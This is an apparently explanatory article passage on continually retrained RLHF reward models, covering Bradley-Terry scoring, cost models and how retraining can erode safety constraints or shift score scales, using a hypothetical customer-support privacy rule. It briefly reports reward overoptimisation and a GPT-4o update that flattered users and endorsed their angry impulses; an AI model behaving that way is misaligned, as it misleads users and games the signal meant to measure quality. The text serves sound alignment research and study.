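# Stability and forgetting when reward models are continually retrained

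## What reward models are and why they are retrained

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, meant to track how much people would prefer that response to others. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot write down the rule behind their choice, and RLHF uses those judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores.

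A reward model stands in for human judges because training needs far more judgements than people can supply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and detailed account from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used about half a million prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, and every response needed a score. A reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, users ask for new things, and the company changes its mind about what a good answer is. Developers therefore retrain it, sometimes many times, and each new version replaces one that has already shaped a policy.

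### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Most developers turn such labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a person prefers one response to the other as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

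Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, $y_c$ is the response the person chose, and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives a response $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one response leads by one point, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and with a lead of three points it is 95%. Using the logistic function assumes something about how inconsistent people are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that it corresponds to one kind of random noise in their judgements, and that other kinds give other losses.

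Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the labels people really gave become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, on average over all the pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.05 to this loss when the model scores the chosen response three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores it three points below, so training mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this loss unchanged in *CharacterFlywheel*, their account of Meta's social chat models.

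The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. A score of 4 means nothing by itself. Nie and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to pick difficult training prompts by their low average scores. Long conversations generally got lower scores, and the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

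Suppose a company trains a customer-support assistant, and its first reward model learns from 100,000 preference pairs. Most concern ordinary matters such as correct answers, tone and length. In 2,000 of them, the rejected response reveals something about another customer, such as an address or an order, and the chosen response does not. Only these 2,000 pairs teach the model the rule "never reveal another customer's data". The rule exists in the model only as a tendency to score leaking responses lower. A model that ranked every privacy pair wrongly and every other pair correctly would still be 98% accurate on the full set.

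### What the policy maximises, and where a penalty enters

Once the scorer exists, the policy $\pi$ trains against it. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is the KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference. The weight $\beta$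 sets how strongly the penalty counts. Most code subtracts the penalty from each response's score, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains.

How much the divergence penalty restrains the policy varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point. They suspected it was unnecessary. Nie and colleagues used a running average of earlier checkpoints as the reference, so the reference changed during training.

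A reward model can carry a prohibition inside its single score, as the support company's does. The alternative is a penalty model $c(x,y)$, a second learned function that scores how far a response breaks a constraint. (The literature often calls it a cost model.) Its output can enter as a weighted subtraction, so that the policy maximises $r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$ less the KL penalty, with $\lambda$ as the price of a violation. Or it can enter as a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes this version out: maximise the same objective as before, subject to

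$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest average cost that the developers will accept.

In code, limiting the cost is similar to subtracting it from the reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which separated the reward model from the cost model, alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$, the weight on the cost. The weight rises while a running average of the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the limit works as a subtraction whose weight adjusts automatically. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed weight, with a penalty that applies only when the mean cost of a batch exceeds the threshold.

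A limit on the average cost can allow rare but serious failures. Suppose 2% of the support company's prompts invite a leak, a leaking response has a cost of 5, and every other response has a cost of −1. An assistant that leaked on every one of those prompts would have an average cost of −0.88, well under a limit of zero. Later variants tighten the condition. One of them, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

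Penalty models also differ from reward models in how they are trained. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same pairwise loss, but with the more harmful response scoring higher, and adds a term that uses a safe or unsafe label on each response to push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Zero therefore marks the border between permitted and forbidden responses, a fixed point that ordinary reward models don't have. If a new version of the penalty model shifts all its scores, that border moves.

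### One retraining round

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the cycle using a dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$ that grows each round. In round two, the support company samples prompts, generates two responses to each with its existing assistant (the current policy), and has annotators mark the better one. It adds these pairs to the first 100,000 in $\mathcal{D}_1$ to form $\mathcal{D}_2$. It then fits a new reward model $r_2$ to $\mathcal{D}_2$ and trains a new policy $\pi_2$ against $r_2$. The company deploys $\pi_2$ to customers, and the responses from $\pi_2$ supply the pairs for round three.

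In this loop, each reward model affects the data used to train the next one. Bai and colleagues worried about this because reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, which makes the next batch of response pairs less varied. They partly addressed the problem by showing annotators responses from several snapshots of the policy at once.

### Why a scorer goes out of date

The most basic reason to retrain a reward model is that the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that human feedback covers a tiny part of what a language model can write, and that a reward model may give quite wrong values to the rest. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model of 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from that date's batch of pre-recorded conversations,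 but on only 56 to 58% in the next three batches. On live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50 and 51% in October, which is about chance level. These drops have several causes, since the product and the annotators' questions changed along with the policy.

Training a policy against a reward model can also make high scores unreliable. Bai and colleagues split their preference pairs in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one model while holding out the other for comparison. The two models' scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-out model did, a sign of overoptimisation, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. They attributed this to a shortage of labelled pairs among very good responses. Fresh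 pairs from the latest policy fill that gap, and at equal dataset size their crowdworkers preferred a policy trained with such pairs.

Meta had the same problem in production. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12 of Meta's chat model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65% for successful releases. On internal traffic, version 12 won only 43.7%. In the live test, depth of engagement (roughly, how much users used the product) fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues responded by capping the reward model's win rate at 65%. This is a sensible precaution, but it is based on one bad release out of eight.

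Reward models are also retrained to cover harms and failings that nobody had labelled because nobody had met them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions that the company was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Excessive agreement with the user is a much more serious fault in that setting than in a chat about recipes. At Meta, user traffic showed the model answering Hindi speakers in English, and the team found that the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi prompts. They collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model, along with new training data for the policy, and cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%.

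Developers also revise their standards. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided that their model used too many emojis, and changed both the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. Old labels remain correct when the policy drifts or a new harm appears, and the reward model only needs more labels, but a change in standards makes some old labels wrong. Training on those labels teaches the reward model the old standard. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines nearly constant over the whole project, and they credit that decision for the lack of conflict between their old and new batches.

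### Documented practice, and five kinds of update

Regular retraining goes back at least to Bai and colleagues, who updated reward models and policies roughly every week. Each time, they trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons combined. Meta provides the fullest recent record, which covers 15 versions of its chat model between January 2024 and April 2025 and labels reward models with the date of their last batch of data. The four dates that Nie and colleagues report in late 2024 are 25 to 41 days apart. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training and a mixture of reward signals, but it gives no versions or dates for the reward models.

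"Retraining" can refer to different operations. Training from scratch on all data means starting each round from the same language model and fitting it to every pair collected so far. Bai's team and Meta's team both did this, and Meta's started from Llama 3.1 70B, the company's own general-purpose model. Fine-tuning the last version on new data takes less compute because the old pairs aren't processed again, but the loss then no longer includes them. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) avoids fine-tuning the previous round's models further because repeated training on the same data encourages overfitting.

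Incremental updating replaces the large batch with a stream of small changes, at the extreme one per new label, and some methods make these changes while the policy is still training. Theorists favor this setting, and in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) each iteration adds one preference pair and refits the reward to the whole dataset. Refitting this often would take far too much compute for a modern language model, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches.

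When the scorer is a general language model following a rubric written in plain language, editing the rubric requires no training. For example, the harmlessness prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contains a yes-or-no question about whether a response is offensive, assists a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without due care. The support company could add or delete a line about other customers' data in a minute.

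Finally, a developer can add a scorer or reweight the existing ones. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. This is an early assessment, and no published experiment isolates the effect of the new signal. But a scorer in a weighted sum can lose influence even if its own parameters don't change.

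For the support company, an update by any of these routes can fail in three ways. The first is a lost constraint, where the new scorer may rate a friendly, complete answer containing another customer's address above a polite refusal. The second is a scale shift, where the scorer may rank every response as before but shift or stretch the scores, so that the $\beta$, the penalty weight or the limit chosen for the old version no longer has the same effect. The third is an unsettled policy, where the assistant's behaviour may swing or deteriorate because responses that used to earn high scores no longer do.

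## How a retrained reward model loses an earlier constraint

Suppose the support company's retrained reward model now ranks an answer containing another customer's address above a polite refusal. Before calling this a fault, the company has to check whether it asked for the change, since standards do change over time. At Meta, Nie and colleagues changed the questions they asked annotators in response to user feedback, new product features such as image generation, and new failures. But they always asked whether a response refused without good reason and whether it repeated a template.

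Relabelling the old pair under today's rules usually shows whether the model has forgotten a rule or the rule has changed. If annotators still choose the refusal and the new model does not, the model has forgotten the rule. If the company has since decided that joint account holders may hear about each other's orders, some old labels are now wrong, and a model that disagrees with them is right. An intended change can also cause forgetting. A company that wants fewer needless refusals may tell its annotators to mark them down, and the model may learn from those pairs to give all refusals low scores, including the ones that protect customers.

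The unintended kind of loss can come about in several ways, and more than one may be at work in the same update.

### Interference: new pairs that push against old ones

A reward model learns in small steps. For each batch of new pairs, training computes the gradient $g_{\text{new}}$, which is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ the opposite way. The same step changes the loss on the old pairs, whose gradient is $g_{\text{old}}$. To a first approximation,

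$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;-\;\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The inner product $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. If it is negative, the step that lowers the loss on the new pairs raises the loss on the old ones, which is called interference. *HPSv3++* (2026) computes this inner product at every training step of an image reward model to detect interference.

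The approximation leaves out a term in $\eta^2$ that depends on how sharply the old loss curves. A model that has just finished training on the old pairs is near a minimum of their loss, where almost any step increases that loss slightly, even one at right angles to the old gradient. Over thousands of steps, the total increase can be large.

A toy version of the company's model illustrates interference. It scores a response as $w_d\,d + w_p\,p$, where $d$ is 1 if the response gives specific details and $p$ is 1 if it reveals another customer's data. After round one, $w_d = 1$ and $w_p = -4$. A refusal has neither feature and scores 0, three points above a leaking answer, which has both and scores −3.

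In round two the company fine-tunes only on new pairs, each with a detailed, harmless answer and a vague, harmless one. Annotators usually choose the detailed answer, and training raises $w_d$ until the predicted preference matches the observed one. If annotators choose detail 90% of the time, $w_d$ settles at 2.2 and the refusal still scores 1.8 points higher than the leaking answer. If they choose it 99% of the time, $w_d$ settles at 4.6 and the leaking answer scores 0.6 points higher than the refusal. In both cases $w_p$ stays at −4 because no new pair contains a leak, but in the second case the reward for detail exceeds that penalty.

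Nobody can read the weights of a real reward model like this, so the evidence for such collisions is less direct. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, their name for reward models, on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying the proportions in steps of 10%. Models trained only on helpfulness pairs scored far below chance, which is about 50%, on harmlessness pairs, and the reverse was also true. The helpfulness-only models had learned something that led them to prefer the wrong response on harmlessness pairs, so a model's accuracy on those pairs could fall below 50% as it drifts towards pure helpfulness.

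In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness-only models' accuracy on harm tests by 12 points and slightly raised their accuracy on helpfulness tests. Nearly half of the neurons they identified were linked to both goals. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness-only model and from a harmlessness-only model shifted the behaviour of a model trained on both in opposite directions.

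This competition made the mixed models less accurate on some tests. On pairs that test whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models were right 95.8% of the time, while the mixed models got right only 43% of the pairs that at least one of the single-goal models had got right. This retention rate averaged 57% for helpfulness tests and 62% for harmlessness tests. The helpfulness average overstates the loss, because on several adversarial tests the mixed models were about as accurate as the helpfulness-only ones, and retention was low because the harmlessness-only models happened to do much better. Tanwar and Atanasova show that two goals can compete for the same neurons in a small model, which is the condition for interference. However, they trained the mixed models on both kinds of data at once, so they did not test retraining, where a model learns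 one goal after the other.

### Dilution: a shrinking share of the data

The obvious remedy for the toy model is to keep the privacy pairs in the training data. As soon as leaking answers began to score higher than the answers preferred in those pairs, the loss on the pairs would rise and training would push $w_p$ further down. Bai's and Meta's teams both retrained on everything they had collected, which keeps earlier pairs in training, but those pairs make up a smaller share of the data with every round.

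The company began with 2,000 privacy pairs out of 100,000, or 2%. If it adds five further rounds of 100,000 pairs without collecting any more of them, it has 2,000 out of 600,000, or 0.33%. The average loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{300}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{privacy}} + \tfrac{299}{300}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

and the privacy rule has one-sixth of its former weight. With random batches of 128 pairs, about 8% of batches contained no privacy pair in round one. After the five extra rounds, 65% contain none, so in most steps nothing opposes whatever the other pairs are doing to the rule.

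A model with enough spare capacity, trained for long enough, can learn a clear-cut rule from 0.33% of the data as well as from 2%, because fitting the privacy pairs doesn't worsen its fit to the other pairs. In practice, training usually stops early and penalizes large weights, so the share matters. Suppose a single weight $w$ encodes the rule, so that the refusal scores $w$ points above the leaking answer, and training adds a penalty of $0.0005\,w^2$ to the average loss. At a 2% share, $w$ settles at about 2.1, and the model predicts an 89% preference for the refusal. At 0.33%, $w$ settles at about 0.9, and the prediction falls to 72%. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but a later update that added one point to every detailed answer, including the leaking one, would now reverse the ranking, which it would not have done at the 2% share in round one.

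Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work out what happens in the extreme case, for models that generate outputs instead of scoring them. They treat such a model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability $\beta$ and new behaviour with probability $1-\beta$. If the two kinds of output do not overlap and the training data contain only new behaviour, the loss is

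$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \beta$$

This loss is smallest at $\beta = 0$. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly, because the loss does not favour keeping probability on outputs that never appear in the data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best value of $\beta$ is $\lambda$.

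This result applies only loosely to reward models. A generator has to divide a fixed amount of probability among its outputs, so it retains an old behaviour in proportion to that behaviour's share of the training data. A reward model's scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so 0.33% of the data can sustain a rule at full strength if the rule is easy to distinguish from everything else. The result applies more closely when that share is zero, because then nothing in the training data reinforces the old behaviour in either kind of model.

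### Missing violations: obedience removes the evidence

The company collected no privacy pairs for five rounds, perhaps because there were few to collect. A pair teaches the privacy rule only if one response leaks and the other does not, and the responses come from the company's own assistant. When about 1% of the assistant's responses leaked, 100,000 pairs contained roughly 2,000 such pairs. Training against the first reward model made the assistant leak less often. If it now leaks once in 10,000 responses, the next 100,000 pairs will contain about 20.

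Over successive versions of Meta's chat model, the rate at which it violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. If violations occur independently in the two responses of a pair, the proportion of pairs with exactly one violation falls from 39% to 11%. Nie and colleagues partly made up for this loss with a separate annotation task, in which annotators mildly challenged the model to see whether it would abandon the character it was meant to play. Provoking violations is more expensive than sampling ordinary traffic, but ordinary traffic contains fewer of them as the model improves.

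Having fewer violations to label does more than make estimates noisy. It can change which scores fit the data best, even with unlimited data and annotators who never change their minds. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for the Bradley-Terry model. Let $P(y\succ y')$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $r^{\pi}$ be the scores that fit best when a policy $\pi$ supplies the responses. They first show that for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can produce,

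$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y\succ y')\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\sigma\big(r^{\pi}(y)-r^{\pi}(y')\big)\big]$$

The best-fitting reward model matches each response's average win rate against the responses the policy tends to produce, but it may get individual comparisons wrong. If human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, it gets those comparisons right too, and the policy makes no difference. Munos and colleagues prove that if preferences don't follow the rule, some other policy that can produce the same responses, but in different proportions, leads to different score gaps.

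The proof takes a pair $y, y'$ whose win probability the fitted model gets wrong and makes $y'$ more common. Because the true and fitted probabilities for this pair differ, the true and fitted average win rates of $y$ shift by different amounts. The old scores no longer satisfy the equation, so the best scores must change.

A small example shows that this can reverse a constraint. One prompt has three responses: a refusal, a leaking answer and a vague answer. When annotators compare the refusal with the leaking answer, they choose the refusal 90% of the time, since it mentions privacy and draws their attention to the leak. When they compare the leaking answer with the vague one, the leaking answer just looks helpful, and they choose it 70% of the time. They prefer the refusal to the vague answer 60% of the time. No three Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these numbers, because the first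 two would imply that the refusal beats the vague answer 95% of the time. The table gives the best fit when the three responses are equally common, and when a well-behaved assistant produces 90% vague answers, 9.9% refusals and 0.1% leaks.

| Comparison | True preference | Fit, equal proportions | Fit, well-behaved assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over leaking answer | 90% | 74% | 45% |
| Leaking answer over vague answer | 70% | 54% | 65% |
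| Refusal over vague answer | 60% | 76% | 60% |

When the comparisons are in equal proportions, the refusal scores about one point higher than the leaking answer. When they come from the well-behaved assistant, the leaking answer scores 0.2 points higher. The order reverses because the leaking answer is now compared with the refusal so rarely that its score depends almost entirely on comparisons with vague answers. The annotators' preferences did not change, and there was no shortage of data.

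Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model from one round diverges from the next round's and that developers have to relearn it completely. They recommend replacing it with a model that reads both responses together and predicts which one people prefer, since the correct prediction does not depend on where the responses came from. They add that with limited data such a model would still be less reliable on comparisons it has rarely seen. Their theorem does not show how large the effect would be in a real language model, and the numbers in the table come from preferences chosen to illustrate it.

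### Underdetermination: equal accuracy, different scores elsewhere

The theorem compares policies that can all produce the same responses. If leaking answers no longer appear in the data at all, the new pairs do not determine those answers' scores. Many reward models then fit the data equally well, and which one the company gets depends on the starting point and on chance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how far equally good reward models can differ. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training distribution. For dialogue,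 the largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models differed much more when used to choose responses. Given 16 candidate responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first more than half the time, at every model size, in both dialogue and summarisation. Each model also scored its own top choices far higher than models from other pretraining runs did. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies by reinforcement learning, agreement between reward models on how to rank the policies' outputs declined, most when the KL penalty was weak.

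The support company's case is milder in one way, because it would normally start every round from the same language model, and reward models that share a pretraining run agreed more closely. But each of its rounds changes the data as well as the seed. Its reward models can also easily differ in how they score leaking answers, since a careful assistant no longer produces any for the training set or the test set. If the policy later produces one, the reward model could give it almost any score.

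More recent work finds the same gap in larger models. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others that were supposed to measure the same thing. They took the training labels from a smaller reward model to imitate a supervisor that is weaker than the system it supervises. One model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its smaller teacher by 1.48 points on held-out pairs from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. In other combinations, the larger model did worse than its teacher on the unfamiliar dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning pulls a model's internal representations towards features peculiar to the training set. Human labels might lead to smaller gaps, but accuracy on the training distribution would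 not reveal them in either case.

### Why the average barely moves

A developer who watches only the overall accuracy or the average loss is unlikely to notice a lost constraint. Suppose the new reward model's accuracy on the privacy slice falls from 95% to 60%, and the slice makes up 0.33% of both the test set and the training data. That drop lowers overall accuracy by $35 \times 0.0033$, or about 0.12 percentage points.

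On a test set of 10,000 pairs, this amounts to about 12 additional errors, all among 33 privacy pairs. If overall accuracy is around 70%, the random choice of test pairs shifts it by about half a point, four times the effect of these errors. A one-point improvement on everything else would hide the additional errors and make the update look like a success. The training loss is no more sensitive. If the average loss on privacy pairs quadruples from 0.2 to 0.8, the average over all pairs rises by 0.002. If the company builds its test set from the latest round's data, which contain hardly any leaks, neither accuracy nor average loss changes.

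Published comparisons of reward models can also hide weaker safety constraints when they report only one overall score. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, reports that among the ten best reward models overall, those that rank high on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. Replacing one of these ten models with another could therefore raise the overall score while weakening safety constraints.

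Accuracy on the slice is far more informative, because it shows each negative flip, a pair that the old version judged correctly and the new version gets wrong. But it counts a lead of 0.1 points and a lead of three points as equally correct, so a constraint can lose most of its strength before any pair flips. Tanwar and Atanasova found that even when their mixed models still ranked a pair correctly, the scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores.

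### What happens when training goals follow one another

The closest thing to a controlled test of sequential forgetting in language-model preferences comes from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy straight from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still involves a reward, but an implicit one:

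$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response has a high implicit reward if the trained policy is more likely to produce it than the reference policy is. The margin of a pair is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's.

Bhandari and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, and trained only small added matrices, about 1% of the model's size. They trained on one goal, then on a second without any data from the first, and tested both goals after each stage. They did this for two goals from each of four datasets, in both orders, with up to 9,000 training pairs per stage. Their margins compare the policy with the original model at both stages. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no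 change. The table shows results for the first goal before and after training on the second.

| Dataset | First goal, then second | Margin on first goal | Accuracy on first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
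| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

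Training on helpfulness reduced the harmlessness margin on Bai et al.'s HH-RLHF dataset by about a quarter. Bhandari and colleagues fairly call this partial rather than catastrophic forgetting, since the policy remained well above its starting point. But harmlessness accuracy lost a third of its gain over the 50% baseline after a single stage of at most 9,000 pairs. When the training order was reversed, helpfulness lost two-thirds of its gain.

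The other datasets show that retraining does not always cause forgetting. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, and harmlessness learned from them was unaffected by helpfulness training. Instruction-following and honesty, which reward much the same responses, strengthened each other. A rule like "never reveal another customer's data" might resemble the PKU pairs if its violations are obvious, or the subtler HH-RLHF pairs if an otherwise excellent answer can contain a leak that is hard to notice.

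Averages also hid differences between pairs. When helpfulness training came before harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points, so large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. On HH-RLHF, in the same order, Bhandari and colleagues sorted the helpfulness pairs by how confidently the policy had ranked them after the first stage. The quarter ranked most confidently lost the most, while the quarter ranked least confidently lost nothing on average.

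Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether interference caused the forgetting, by measuring the angle between the gradients of the first and second goals. In all eight runs it was close to 90 degrees, with an average cosine between −0.007 and 0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition. They take this as evidence that direct opposition is not the main cause, and suggest drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the old data instead. This conclusion seems too strong. The gradients were just as close to right angles on UltraFeedback, where training on honesty nearly doubled the instruction-following margin. Since the measurement did not detect such a large benefit, it could easily miss a harm. It was also taken only five to eight times per run, on a fixed reference batch, and they themselves call the evidence suggestive.

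All of this applies to a separate reward model only by analogy. In DPO the reward is a ratio of the policy's own probabilities, so anything that changes how the policy writes also changes its reward. A separate reward model has its own parameters and outputs a single number, and it could forget either more or less than a DPO policy does. The study also used only one base model and one random seed. *COPR* (2024), an earlier work on continual preference learning, reported that performance on the previous task dropped markedly each time the task changed, but it also measured policies rather than reward models.

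Direct measurements of forgetting in separate language reward models are scarce. *FLoRA* (2025) demonstrates what it calls catastrophic reward forgetting after naive fine-tuning, but in a reward model for a robot closing a drawer. An experiment that would settle the matter for the support company would train a language reward model on data that include a constraint, update it for several rounds on data that do not, and report its accuracy on the constraint slice after each round. Published results of that kind are hard to find.

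The closest evidence from a working product is encouraging. Nie and colleagues tested successive versions of Meta's reward model on every batch of annotated conversations, old and new. Later versions were as accurate on the older batches as earlier versions, or slightly more so. But Meta had kept all the old pairs in the training data, so the result is little evidence about fine-tuning on new data alone. The batches also covered chat quality in general, and losing a rule that applied to one pair in 300 would have changed accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

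## How retraining changes the scale of the scores

Meta's later reward models stayed fairly accurate on old batches, but this accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Two versions of a reward model can agree on every pair and still give quite different scores. All the scores for a prompt may move up or down together (a change of offset), or the gaps between responses may grow or shrink (a change of spread). Either change can make a weight or limit that the developer chose for the old version unsuitable for the new one.

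### The comparisons leave the offset free

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a retrained model can add any amount $C(x)$ to all its scores for a prompt $x$ and fit the labels equally well. The amount can differ for every prompt because it cancels within each pair. Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with this when they combined several reward models by taking the lowest or the median score. If each model has its own $C(x)$, the lowest score may just come from the model with the lowest offset. The same problem arises when comparing successive versions of a model. If a polite refusal scored 0.4 last month and scores −2.1 now, the company can't tell from those two numbers whether refusals now score lower relative to other answers.

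Because the labels don't determine the offset, it depends on incidental things such as the random starting values of the output layer, the order of the batches and any regularisation. More data of the same kind doesn't determine it either. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, under certain smoothness conditions, the fitted scores approach the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant.

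Each prompt has its own free offset because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts would link these offsets, and enough such comparisons would leave a single free constant for the whole model. Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the labels contain fewer errors. A larger reward model did the labelling in their experiments, but people may find it harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of a refund.

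### Training fits the spread, but many things move it

Doubling every gap between scores changes the loss because it changes the predicted probabilities. If 75% of annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1 points. If 90% prefer it, the best-fitting gap is 2.2 points. The model also sets the unit of the scores, because Bradley-Terry fixes the scale of the noise in annotators' judgements at 1 (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, 2026).

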